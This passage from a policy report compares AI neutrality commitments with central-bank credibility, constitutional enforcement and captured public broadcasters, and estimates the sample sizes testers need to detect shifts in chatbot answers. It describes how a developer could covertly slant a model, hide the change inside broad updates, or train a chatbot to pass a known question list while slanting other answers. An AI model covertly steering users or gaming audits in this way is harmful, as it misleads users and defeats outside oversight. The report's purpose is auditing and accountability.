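When outsiders catch one breach in ten and forgive it after one period, the promise achieves very little. A permanent loss of trust would offset the poor detection almost exactly, but users seem unlikely to abandon a useful chatbot forever over one slanted answer about a tax bill. The figures also assume that people agree on when to withdraw their trust and for how long, a coordination problem that Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, thinks these models leave unsolved.

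### A developer with trust to spend

For an AI developer, π is the slant in its answers and πᵉ is the slant that users expect and allow for. The number *b* is the owner's gain from slant that users don't expect, and *a* is the harm that the slant itself does to the owner, for example through worse answers and lost customers. If everyone expected the chatbot to favour its owner's party, they would discount what it said, as they do with a party newspaper. The slant would still harm the owner but would influence hardly anyone. Steering is therefore most valuable to a developer with a reputation for balance.

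The gain *b* also changes over time. Barro and Gordon extend their model to a bank that observes *b* before it acts. The best policy the bank can sustain is to create less inflation than people expect in quiet periods, which builds credibility, and to use that credibility to create surprise inflation in emergencies such as wars. This is sensible for a central bank that acts in the public's interest, but the same pattern would be alarming in a chatbot. A developer could give balanced answers for three years and slant them in the month before an election, or while a legislature was voting on a law that affected the company. A long clean record doesn't rule this out, so testers should do more of their testing when the developer has the most to gain.

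A short horizon has a similar effect. An owner who plans to sell the company, or who cares more about one election than about the business afterwards, has a low *q*. At *q* = 0.5, the lowest believable promise is a third of the discretionary level, even if outsiders catch every breach. To make a stricter promise believable, such an owner would have to face some penalty besides lost trust.

### When outsiders see the result but not the decision

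*Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) models a central bank that controls inflation imperfectly. According to Rogoff's summary, the public never learns how much of a price rise the bank intended and how much came from a bad forecast of the demand for money.

*Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) models inflation as the growth of the money supply minus a disturbance to money demand. An honest bank forecasts the disturbance and sets money growth at its inflation target plus the forecast. Suppose the target is 2%, the bank expands the money supply by 5%, and the disturbance turns out to be 1%. Inflation is then 4%. An honest bank that wrongly forecast a 3% disturbance would produce this result, but so would a dishonest bank that correctly forecast 1% and deliberately added two points to money growth.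 People eventually learn that the disturbance was 1%, but never learn what the bank had forecast.

Announcing its forecast doesn't help the bank, because a bank that wanted more inflation would announce a high one. The economists Oh and Garfinkel conclude that the bank can't reveal its forecast both credibly and precisely, even if it would prefer to have no secrets. An honest developer that blames a shift on a side effect of training is in much the same position, since a dishonest one would give the same excuse. The honest developer would be more convincing if it had given an outside auditor dated predictions before the release, since it couldn't adjust them afterwards to fit the complaint.

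Reputation can still restrain the bank in Canzoneri's model, but only if people stop trusting the bank whenever inflation passes some limit, even though bad luck will sometimes push it over. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007), in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*, use this problem to explain why a visible policy instrument is better than a hidden one. Anyone can look up an exchange rate, so if a bank promises to hold one, people see every deviation, and the bank has no reason to deviate. If it promises a rate of money growth, people see only a noisy signal of what it did. To deter cheating, they have to punish high inflation, which sometimes means punishing a bank that kept its promise.

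False alarms weaken deterrence in the reputation formula too. Suppose a test flags a steering developer with probability *d* and an honest one with probability *f*, and users withdraw their trust for one period after each flag. Honesty then protects a developer less, because an honest developer may still be flagged. The same comparison of gain and loss gives *q*(*d* − *f*)/(1 + *qf*) in place of *q*. This is another addition to Barro and Gordon's model.

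The Bayesian example earlier assumed a test that flags 90% of steered systems. When the developer has no norm, the test's false alarm rate is 60%, and the lowest believable promise at *q* = 0.9 is 70% of the discretionary level. That falls to 20% when the false alarm rate is 10%, and to 12% when the rate is 2%. If the test flags a careful steerer only 20% of the time and has a false alarm rate of 10%, the lowest believable promise is 85% of the discretionary level. Reducing accidental slant therefore also gives the developer more reason to stay honest, by lowering the false alarm rate. At a rate of 60%, an honest developer would lack its users' trust in over a third of all periods, and might reasonably conclude that honesty wasn't worthwhile.

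A system prompt can be a visible instrument, like an exchange rate, if the developer publishes it and outsiders can confirm that the published text is the one in use. Post-training is a hidden instrument. For Atkeson and colleagues, an instrument should be "tight", meaning closely linked to the result, as well as visible. A published instruction to be balanced may control the answers only loosely if training has already tilted the model. A developer might therefore have good reasons to correct slant through training, even though outsiders would learn less about what it had done.

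A developer might also prefer methods that outsiders can't follow. Rogoff describes a model by Cukierman and Meltzer in which a central bank has incentives to control the money supply imprecisely so it can hide its intentions. A developer could similarly hide a deliberate change to political answers in a large update that alters hundreds of other behaviours. A commitment could make this harder by requiring the developer to separately release changes to its handling of contested questions.

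### Benchmarks and duties to explain

The economist John Taylor proposed a formula in 1993 that anyone can use to judge an interest-rate decision:

interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y*

All the figures are percentages. Inflation is π, and *y* is how far the economy's output is above the level it can sustain. With output at its sustainable level, the formula gives 4% when inflation is 2% and 7% when inflation is 4%. Central banks don't follow the Taylor rule mechanically, but economists use it as a benchmark. When the actual rate is two points below the formula's, they can ask the bank why, and the bank may have a good answer.

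The rule is hard to check because *y* depends on the sustainable level of output, which nobody can observe directly. With inflation at 3%, an economist who thinks output is at that level calculates a rate of 5.5%. One who thinks output is 4% below it calculates 3.5%. If the bank sets 3.5%, the first economist will conclude that it deviated from the rule by two percentage points, while the second will conclude that it followed the rule exactly. OpenAI's rule on how much attention each viewpoint should get is hard to check for the same reason.

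In Britain, the government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer explaining why and what the Bank intends to do. The national statistics office calculates the inflation figure, so the Bank can't avoid writing the letter by choosing a more flattering measure. The letter is required even if nobody has accused the Bank of anything, and a jump in energy prices is an acceptable explanation.

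The explanatory letter is probably the easiest central bank practice for AI developers to copy. An independent group could regularly measure how far approval of a chatbot's answers differs between the two political sides. Whenever the gap passed a published limit, the developer would have to write a letter within a month saying which part of the system had changed, who had approved the change and why. A developer that was steering answers would have to put specific lies in writing, which an employee or a leaked document could later contradict, while an honest developer would lose little by explaining an accident. The letter would still be only the developer's own account, though, and it could be vague if no one had the power to ask follow-up questions.

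### Would a rule have exposed Nixon?

In 1971 and 1972, President Richard Nixon pressed Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns for easy money ahead of the presidential election. Burton Abrams documented the pressure in a 2006 article based on Nixon's secret White House tapes. The episode is the closest historical parallel to covert steering by a government, because the public saw the interest rates but not the conversations, and the official who set the rates was supposed to be independent.

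Taylor's formula didn't exist at the time, and if it had, it would probably have raised questions without settling them. Burns could have defended low rates by saying that output was far below its sustainable level, and economists would have disagreed about that in good faith. The formula also uses measured inflation, so outsiders would have relied on a number that Nixon had held down by freezing wages and prices in August 1971.

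Even an undeniable deviation would not have shown that Nixon caused it, because a central banker can keep rates too low through poor judgment. The direct evidence of pressure came from Nixon's tapes, which he didn't make for the public. Even the tapes don't fully settle what Burns would have done without the pressure. Thomas Drechsel has since used archival records of contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials to estimate the effects of political pressure, and finds that it raises prices. But he relies on the Nixon–Burns episode to distinguish pressure from ordinary contact, so his estimates also depend on knowing what happened in private.

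A checkable rule might have been more useful to Burns than to outsiders. He could have told Nixon that everyone would see the deviation and ask about it. Similarly, an engineer whose boss wants a line added to the system prompt could point out that the published commitment forbids it. If the boss gave way, the commitment would have prevented steering without outsiders ever hearing about the attempt.

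### The case for discretion

Many central bankers think economists are too fond of rules, and the bankers have a good argument. Nobody can foresee every kind of trouble an economy will face, and a bank bound by a rule may be unable to respond as a crisis gets worse. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, the public also gains from flexibility, because a bank that responds to its own forecasts makes inflation easier for everyone else to predict.

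Barro and Gordon's model puts a value on what a rigid rule gives up. If *b* varies and the bank could commit to the ideal response, its expected loss would be −σ²/2*a*, where σ² is the variance of *b*. A promise of constant zero inflation has a loss of zero, so the flexible policy is better, and its advantage grows as circumstances become more variable. However, Barro and Gordon find that reputation alone can't enforce the ideal policy.

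AI developers also need to act quickly. Few people would have wanted xAI to wait out a three-month notice period before stopping Grok 3's answers about who deserves the death penalty. It would make more sense to let developers act at once and require them to publish each emergency change soon afterwards.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, worked out how much freedom a central bank should have when it knows things the public doesn't. For a broad class of economies, the best arrangement is a simple cap on inflation, with the bank free to do as it likes below the cap. The cap should be lower when the bank has more to gain from surprising people, and higher when its private information matters more. If the temptation is severe enough and the information unimportant enough, the bank should have no discretion.

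In an example from the 2003 working-paper version, Athey and colleagues write θ for what only the bank knows about the economy. If the bank could commit itself in advance, the ideal inflation rate would be θ/2. An unrestrained bank would choose θ/2 + *U*, where *U* is the natural rate of unemployment. It would respond to its private information exactly as the public would like, but overshoot by *U* every time. A cap on inflation limits the overshoot when inflation would be highest, but also removes some useful flexibility in those cases.

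A cap suits a neutrality commitment well because outsiders can check whether the slant exceeded it without knowing the developer's reasons. The cap should differ by subject. It should be close to zero for answers about the developer's owner, its competitors or election candidates, because the developer has a lot to gain from slanting those answers and rarely has private information that would justify doing so. It could be higher for a fast-moving news story, where the developer may know about a flood of fake sources before anyone else does. However, Athey and colleagues assume that society can legislate the cap, and a voluntary promise has no law behind it.

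### Where the comparison breaks

A central bank's surprise inflation is supposed to help the public, at least briefly, by lowering unemployment. Users get nothing from covert steering, so banning it completely would sacrifice less than banning surprise inflation, as long as the developer can still correct mistakes.

In most other respects, AI neutrality commitments are harder to check than inflation targets. Inflation is a single number that a statistics office publishes every month. People may argue about why it is 6%, but hardly anyone disputes that 6% is above a 2% target. They also notice inflation when they buy food. A chatbot gives enormous numbers of answers in private conversations, and two people who ask the same question may get different replies. Someone who reads a subtly slanted answer loses no money and has little reason to compare it with anyone else's. If people do compare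 answers, they may disagree about whether one is slanted. This lowers *d*, and the reputation formula gives poor results when *d* is low.

Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. Testers could similarly ask a chatbot a fixed list of questions and use statistical methods to separate real changes from chance. But a developer that knows the list can train its chatbot to answer those questions fairly and slant the others, whereas a central bank can't use interest rates to keep down the prices of only the goods in the basket.

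## What does constitutional design teach about making breaches count?

Losing its reputation hurts a developer only if many people stop trusting it at about the same time, and the economics of central banking doesn't explain how they would agree to do that. Constitutional scholars have had to explain it, because a government controls the police and the army, and usually no stronger authority can make it obey its own constitution. If a constitution restrains a government anyway, it must be because the people it governs and the officials who work for it enforce the constitution.

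### Whom does a company bind?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. The political theorist Jon Elster used this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain why a rational person might remove some of his own future options. A constitution seems to work the same way for a country, since a majority that expects to panic in wartime can protect free speech while it is still calm.

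Elster later changed his mind. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that a society isn't one person with one will, and that people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others, such as their opponents and later generations.

Self-binding is a poor description of a company that can rewrite its own norm, because Ulysses couldn't untie himself from the mast. In an article about English kings featured in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, Douglass North and Barry Weingast similarly argued that a rule works differently when the ruler can readily revise it, even if the wording is identical.

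Elster's later description fits better. When a chief executive approves a neutrality commitment, it binds the engineers, the product managers and the sales team that would like to please a government client. It also gives the company a public rule to cite when refusing an official who asks for kinder answers. A new chief executive who wanted to drop the commitment would have to do so publicly or break it. The commitment is weakest against whoever controls the company now, and steering by such an owner is the main reason to want a way of detecting covert steering.

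Ulysses depended on his crew to follow his earlier order and ignore his later one. Employees at an AI company could likewise follow a published norm and refuse later orders to break it. Dragu and Polborn study administrators whom a government asks to carry out rights violations. An official who refuses alone may lose his job, but the policy would stop if most officials refused, so each one's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Dragu and Polborn argue that human rights laws can coordinate those expectations if the laws are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the gist of them, knows that everyone else does, and so on. Publicising the laws can therefore improve compliance even if the officials learn nothing new about right and wrong.

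This should work better against steering through post-training than through the system prompt. Slanting a model in post-training usually involves people who write instructions for raters, prepare data and evaluate the result, and several of them could object. One engineer with the right permissions can edit a system prompt, so an owner needs to find only one who will agree. A company could change this by requiring a second team to approve every prompt edit.

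### The ruler and the two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled enforcing rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups, A and B. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

The numbers are illustrative. If the ruler respects everyone's rights, he gets 5 from holding office and each group gets 10. If he violates A's rights, A loses 4 and he gains 3. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works. If both groups resist, A keeps its rights and the ruler loses his office.

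| Response when the ruler violates A's rights | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Only A resists | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B resists | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Both resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the game is played only once, B does better by not resisting, because it gets 10 instead of 9 whatever A does. A can work this out, and since resisting alone would leave it with 5 instead of 6, it doesn't resist either. The ruler violates A's rights and gets 8.

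B has a reason to help only if the game continues and B might be the next victim. Suppose that if B abandons A now, neither group ever helps the other again, and the ruler violates somebody's rights in every later period. Let *h* be the chance that the victim in any one of those periods is B, and let *q* be the discount factor, as in the reputation formula. Suppose also that joint resistance brings in a new ruler who respects the limits. Then B should resist if

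4*h* × *q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ 1

The left side is the future harm that B avoids, and the right side is what B loses by resisting today. At *q* = 0.9, B should resist if *h* is at least about 3%. But this holds only if B expects A to resist now and to resist on B's behalf later. If each group expects the other to do nothing, both do best by doing nothing. The same people with the same interests can therefore end up with a restrained or an unrestrained ruler, depending on what they expect of each other.

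The economist Thomas Schelling called anything that draws people's attention to one of several possible outcomes, so that each expects the others to choose it, a focal point. A clear written limit on the ruler can be a focal point for A and B. Without one, B may think the ruler has done nothing wrong, or may doubt that A would recognise a violation of B's rights. If both have agreed in advance that a ruler may not imprison people without trial, they can recognise the breach together when he does.

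Weingast applied his framework to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had moved against his Whig opponents with Tory support. When his successor, James II, turned on the Tories too, leaders from both parties joined to replace him in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what he had done wrong. Weingast (2005) later observed in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises like this one. Similarly, it may be easiest to persuade an AI company to commit publicly to neutrality just after a scandal, when users from both parties have had a reason to complain.

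A ruler can also buy B's support. If he gives 1 of the 3 he gains to whichever group he is not exploiting, he still gets 7, which is more than the 5 he would get by behaving. B now gives up 2 by resisting today, and it should resist only if *h* is at least about 24%, nearly nine times the earlier threshold.

An owner who covertly slants a chatbot against one political party may not have to pay anyone, because some supporters of the other party will like the answers better. Under a neutrality commitment, those supporters are supposed to object even to an answer that favors their party, because next year's owner may slant the chatbot the other way. If they are confident that this owner will stay and always be on their side, *h* is close to zero, and even a perfectly clear rule won't give them a selfish reason to complain.

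### Myerson's court

Weingast's groups can see what the ruler has done. Myerson's (2008) *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* examines what happens when a ruler's supporters can't see how he treats the other supporters. A leader needs captains to help him defeat his rivals, and he promises to pay them afterwards. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money. The captains can anticipate this, so they wouldn't join a leader whom nobody could punish.

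Myerson compares three arrangements between a leader and his captains. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, only that captain stops supporting him. A weak court brings the captains together, so they all learn about the cheating. They can't remove him, but none of them will fight for him when the next challenger arrives. A strong court can remove him at once.

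In Myerson's example, the ruler collects 90 a year, challengers arrive every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. (Myerson leaves the unit of time open, and this report uses years.) In the strong-court equilibrium, each side has 30 captains, and each captain needs a promise of 2.5 a year. The ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. Allowing for the risk of defeat and a discount rate of 5%, keeping his promises is worth 100 to him. Paying nobody and keeping the full 90 until the next challenger defeats him is worth 360. A weak court therefore can't deter him, even though every captain would learn that he had cheated. With a strong court, he would lose power immediately and get nothing if he cheated, so he pays.

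In this example, an absolute leader can't credibly recruit anyone if he expects his rivals to have more than about 12 captains. Letting the captains talk to each other in a weak court helps surprisingly little, raising the limit to at most about 16. A strong court, which can depose him, raises it to about 38. A leader who wants power should therefore welcome a strong court, because otherwise nobody will believe his promises.

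For an AI developer, this means that a place to publish evidence of steering is not enough if the people who read it can't do anything for years. Myerson shows that the share of revenue a leader with a weak court can credibly promise his supporters is at most

*p* × λ/(δ + λ)

where *p* is his chance of winning a battle, λ is the rate at which challengers arrive and δ is the discount rate. At even odds, this is 40% if challengers come every five years on average, but only 14% if they come every fifty. Rival AI companies release new models far more often than that, which is encouraging, as long as customers who object to the steering can actually switch.

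The court also gives its members a reason to complain honestly. A captain paid by the leader would lose that income if the court stopped trusting the leader, so he complains only when the leader has really cheated him. Similarly, a business customer that depends on a chatbot has little reason to invent a scandal about it. A rival company would benefit from a false accusation, so people should demand more evidence from it.

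### Who are the captains of an AI company?

Large business customers are probably the nearest equivalent. The developer knows who they are, they pay a lot, and they can write the neutrality commitment into their contracts. But a bank that uses a model to summarise loan applications may not care what the model says about abortion, and replacing it could require months of testing. Governments are also large customers, but a government that likes the slant has little reason to cancel.

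Ordinary users are more like the citizens in Weingast's game. They can leave more easily than citizens can leave a country, which should help. But each user's subscription is worth very little to the developer, and unhappy users who leave one at a time don't form a coalition. Those who stay may also be those who like the slant, which could leave the developer with customers less likely to object next time.

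Employees can see system prompts and training instructions that outsiders can't, so among the people who could detect a breach, they are the most valuable counterparts to Myerson's courtiers. He points out that even a courtier's unexpected absence can alert the others to a problem. If the head of the team that tests political answers resigned, that could also alert people. But employees also leave for better pay, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from explaining why they left.

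Rival firms are the challengers. They give unhappy customers an alternative, and they reduce how much political influence anyone can gain by controlling a single chatbot. The second effect lowers the stakes of politics. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution has to do this as well as provide focal points. Rivals would not give customers an alternative if all the big developers slanted their answers in the same direction, perhaps under pressure from the same government.

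Regulators don't fit either model, because Weingast and Myerson both ask how people can restrain a ruler when nobody has authority over him. An AI company is subject to a government, which is an advantage if the company's owner is steering the answers but a serious problem if the government is.

The mapping is weakest on detection, which matters most for covert steering. A captain knows when he hasn't been paid, and a citizen usually knows when soldiers have taken his house, but a user may never notice a slanted answer. Neither model covers how the victim finds out, so somebody has to test the answers before this coordination can start.

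### Do written limits work?

Many constitutions don't last long enough to restrain anyone. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, report an estimated half-life of sixteen years for democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005.

A government may ignore the rights in its constitution even while the constitution is in force. *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, compared written rights with government behaviour around the world and added case studies of countries including Poland, Russia and Tunisia. It found that rights people exercise as individuals, such as free speech and freedom from torture, made little or no difference on average. Rights people exercise through organisations made more difference, including religious freedom and the rights to form political parties and join a union.

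Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to who can defend each right. A union has members, money, lawyers and a strong interest in its own survival. If a government tries to ban it, the union can sue, strike and call its members into the streets. Someone whom the police have tortured may have none of these resources, and other potential victims don't know they are at risk. Even well-organised groups tend to slow a determined government rather than stop it.

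This evidence comes from comparing countries, so it can't fully separate the effect of a constitution's text from the effects of whatever led the country to adopt it. For example, a country with strong unions is more likely to put union rights in its constitution. But this would make written rights look more effective than they are, so it can't easily explain why some individual rights showed little effect.

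A right to unslanted answers is an individual right, and among the least likely to be upheld, because the harm to each person is small, the victims don't know about it, and no existing organisation depends on the right to survive. If Chilton and Versteeg are correct, a neutrality commitment with nobody to defend it will probably do very little.

### Public broadcasters in Poland and Hungary

Public broadcasters are a closer comparison than constitutions, because many are legally required to be impartial under governments that would prefer they weren't. Poland's Broadcasting Act of 1992 requires public television to be pluralistic, impartial, balanced and independent, and Hungarian law requires balanced public-service news. In both countries, a governing party gained control of the broadcaster, and outsiders documented the result in detail.

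Much of this documentation came from the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Their media monitors record news and current-affairs programmes on several channels during a campaign. They measure how much time each party or candidate gets, and they separately code whether the coverage is positive, neutral or negative. They need both measures because a prime minister makes news by governing, so extra airtime alone is weak evidence of bias. A gap in tone is harder to excuse, particularly when the observers can compare the public channel with private ones covering the same campaign.

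In Hungary, the observers found in 2018 that the public broadcaster had given parties the free airtime the law required, but that its news clearly favoured the ruling coalition. They found biased coverage again in 2022, when the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television to present his programme. In Poland, they criticised the public broadcaster, TVP, after the 2019 parliamentary election. They concluded that it had served as a campaign tool for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election, and found it openly partisan again in 2023.

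Monitoring of this kind shows a deviation but not who ordered it. In Hungary, better evidence of that came from inside the broadcaster. In 2020, Radio Free Europe published recordings of a senior editor telling colleagues, before the 2019 European elections, that the broadcaster didn't support the opposition alliance and that anyone who disliked this could resign.

The reports changed very little while the governing parties remained in power. In Hungary, the media regulator could have acted, but the governing party's parliamentary majority had chosen its members. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2016 that parliament had unlawfully taken the appointment of broadcasting executives away from the constitutional media regulator, but the government left its new system in place. Many supporters of both governments presumably liked the coverage, which put them in the position of group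 B when the ruler treats it well.

TVP changed after the Polish government lost its majority in October 2023. That December, the new parliament passed a resolution on restoring the impartiality of public media, and the culture minister dismissed the broadcaster's management. The legal duty was of some use then, because it gave the new majority a justification. But the takeover was legally doubtful, and some human rights lawyers who had criticised the old TVP also criticised how the minister replaced its management. The observers' reports may have helped turn voters against the old government, but inflation, abortion law and eight years in office are more obvious explanations for its defeat.

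Poland and Hungary are hard tests of a written norm because whoever steered the broadcaster also controlled the state. An AI company's owner usually has much less power over the people who might punish him. Exposure could also matter more for a chatbot. Most Poles already knew which party TVP favoured, so the observers mainly measured a known bias, whereas evidence of covert steering would be news to users. But TVP's slant was much easier to document than a chatbot's would be, because everyone who watches the evening news sees the same programme and can replay it.

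### What else the text needs

Clarity is still necessary. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists it first among the conditions economists set for a self-enforcing constitution. But anyone can publish a clear text. Posner and Vermeule (2007) describe in *The Credible Executive* how a president with bad motives can imitate the statements of one with good motives, which leaves the well-motivated president with no simple way to prove his motives. A developer that plans to steer its AI's answers can likewise copy an honest competitor's neutrality commitment word for word. The honest developer needs to add something that a steerer would lose a lot by copying.

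The easiest addition is an amendment procedure that records every change. If a developer keeps every dated version public, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, it can't easily rewrite the norm after a breach and claim that the norm always allowed the answer. The developer could also publish who approved each change and why. The owner could still weaken the norm, but not without anyone noticing, as long as the company also promises that no private text overrides the public one.

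Somebody also has to declare that a breach has occurred. Hadfield and Weingast show in *What is Law?* that collective punishment can deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer if an institution gives people a common way to classify conduct as wrongful. A small panel could do this for AI answers. It would hear complaints, publish its reasons and rule within a few weeks, while people still cared. It wouldn't need the power to fine anyone, because its main job would be to let business customers, employees and users know that the others had heard the same verdict. Neither the developer nor the government in power should choose the panel's members, since ruling parties in Poland and Hungary packed their constitutional courts with allies. The panel would be much harder to dismiss as partisan if both political sides had accepted its members before any dispute arose.

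The security clause of Magna Carta (1215) told the barons to elect twenty-five of their number to watch King John. If he broke the charter and didn't put things right within forty days of a complaint, the twenty-five could seize his castles and lands. The king got the pope to annul the charter within about ten weeks, and civil war followed. The clause set up a body to declare breaches and gave it armed supporters, but no king who thought he could win a war would accept it for long. An AI developer is more likely to tolerate a panel whose worst penalty is a public finding and some cancelled contracts, particularly if the panel's approval also helps it sell to customers on both sides of politics.

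The organised groups have to exist before the breach. Newspapers, consumer groups, unions and large customers could agree in advance to treat the panel's findings as grounds for specific action, such as reviewing a contract or demanding the relevant system prompt. Political parties are natural candidates because they already have money, lawyers and a strong interest in what chatbots say about them. But each party has a reason to complain only about slant against itself. They would be more useful if they signed a joint promise, before they knew whom the next owner would favour, to object even to breaches that helped them.

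## What measurements can show that an AI system's answers have moved?

Before a newspaper or panel can object to a change in a chatbot's answers, somebody has to show that the answers changed. Two screenshots aren't enough, because a chatbot can give the same person two different answers within a minute, and the developer can reply that the screenshots came from an unusual account or an old version. Testers can rule out most of these explanations, but only if they start collecting answers before they suspect a change.

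### What a tester needs

Testers should use the system that the public uses. Researchers usually prefer an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model, because it is quicker than typing into a website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the websites and the APIs within seconds of each other, using a fresh browser profile for each of five trials. On average, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on accuracy and were slightly more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

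The researchers then added system prompts circulated online to the API requests, but this didn't reliably close the gap. A tester who collects the first answers through the API and later ones through the website could therefore mistake the switch for a change in the system. None of the nine benchmarks measured political slant, so nobody knows how large the gap is for slant. Using the website throughout is safer, and Wang and colleagues have released software that collects answers this way.

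Testers also need to ask each question many times. APIs often have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero the answers should hardly vary. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) still found irregular variation at zero. They asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances in 2024. One answer discussed his approval ratings and his son's business dealings, while a later one discussed classified documents, his age and inflation. The model had no internet access, so the news can't explain the difference. Someone who asked only once on each date might have reported that Google had started to emphasise Biden's age.

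Researchers should ask the same questions each time, including some whose answers don't depend on the news. Cen and colleagues separated questions about the campaign from questions about settled matters, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, and added 32 control questions on subjects like arithmetic and medicine. If the arithmetic answers change on the same day as the political ones, the developer has probably updated the whole system. If only the political answers change, somebody more likely changed how the system handles politics.

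Once a developer withdraws a model version, outsiders can no longer query it, so testers need a dated archive of complete answers. To guard against accusations of tampering, they can publish a cryptographic hash of each day's file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

Finally, a tester needs to know when the developer changed something. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI developers on how well they disclose changes after release. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list showing which version a general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing.

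### Which companies publish their system prompts?

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them. By November 2025 the log listed three updates for Claude Opus 4. The log doesn't cover the API, and the programmer Simon Willison found that the published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. xAI posts the prompts for several Grok products in a public repository, but with gaps.

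Publishing system prompts doesn't seem to have become normal since then. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, noted in July that developers rarely disclose them. In August, Abraham and Bucknall left the content of prompts out of their scorecard because outsiders can't inspect the ones in use. Neither work gives a new count by company.

Regulators may see more than the public does. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. A European official could therefore compare a suspicious answer with a prompt that a journalist has never seen, if the company had signed the code and kept the report up to date.

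A public log is useful even if nobody can prove that it matches the live prompt. As with the explanatory letters, any employee who knew the truth could expose a false entry.

### How many answers are enough?

In a simple example, 5% of a chatbot's political answers are slanted, and an update raises this to 8%. A tester collects the same number of answers before and after the update. A standard test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time when nothing had changed, and would catch a real rise of this size 80% of the time. The number of answers needed from each version is roughly

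*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of slanted answers before and after, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. This gives about 1,060 answers per version. A rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Collecting the answers is cheap. Cen and colleagues paid less than a cent each for short answers from OpenAI's models in 2024, counting the research credits OpenAI gave them. Grading costs more because of the labor. If three people spend two minutes on every answer, grading both versions takes about 210 hours for the larger rise and over 1,600 hours for the smaller one.

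A steerer may also care about only one subject. If a change affects one topic in 1,000, a tester who picks 3,000 topics at random has a 95% chance of including at least one affected topic, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But the tester could still miss the change, because the sample would include only three affected topics on average, and three slanted answers would be hard to notice among 3,000.

The tester would have to compare the answers on each topic with earlier answers on the same topic. At the 5% level, 3,000 comparisons would produce up to 150 false alarms, so each comparison needs a much stricter threshold. Ten answers per topic from each version would be just enough to meet a suitable threshold if the change were total, from no slanted answers to ten out of ten. The test would then need 30,000 answers per version, which would have cost about $200 at the 2024 price. Detecting a subtler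 change would require many more answers.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 a year by chance. A tester could repeat the test with fresh answers after each alarm and act only if the second result was also positive. This would cut the false alarms to about one a year, but lower the chance of catching a real three-point rise on a given day from 80% to 64%. If the rise lasted, the tester would get another chance the next day. The old version might be unavailable by then, so the archive should hold spare answers from it.

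| Result | For a newspaper | For a university | For a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,060 answers per version to detect a rise from 5% to 8% | It can afford this for one chatbot and one subject | It can compare several chatbots after each big update | It can check a three-point limit after every release |
| About 8,200 to detect a rise from 5% to 6% | It shouldn't print a story about a one-point rise in a small sample | It needs automated grading, with people checking a sample | It shouldn't set a limit too tight to measure |
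| 3,000 random topics for a 95% chance of including a rare one | It does better to follow tips and test subjects the owner cares about | It can maintain a broad set of questions and keep some secret | It can ask the developer which topics have special instructions |
| About 18 false alarms a year from daily tests | It should repeat the test before publishing | It should report how many tests it ran, including the negative ones | It should confirm an alarm before opening an inquiry |

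These figures assume that the system behaves the same way when tested as in ordinary use. They also apply most directly to the questions on the list. A newspaper could ask 106 questions ten times each and learn whether the answers to those questions had moved, but it would need a wider selection of questions to make claims about political answers in general.

### Sixteen million answers about an election

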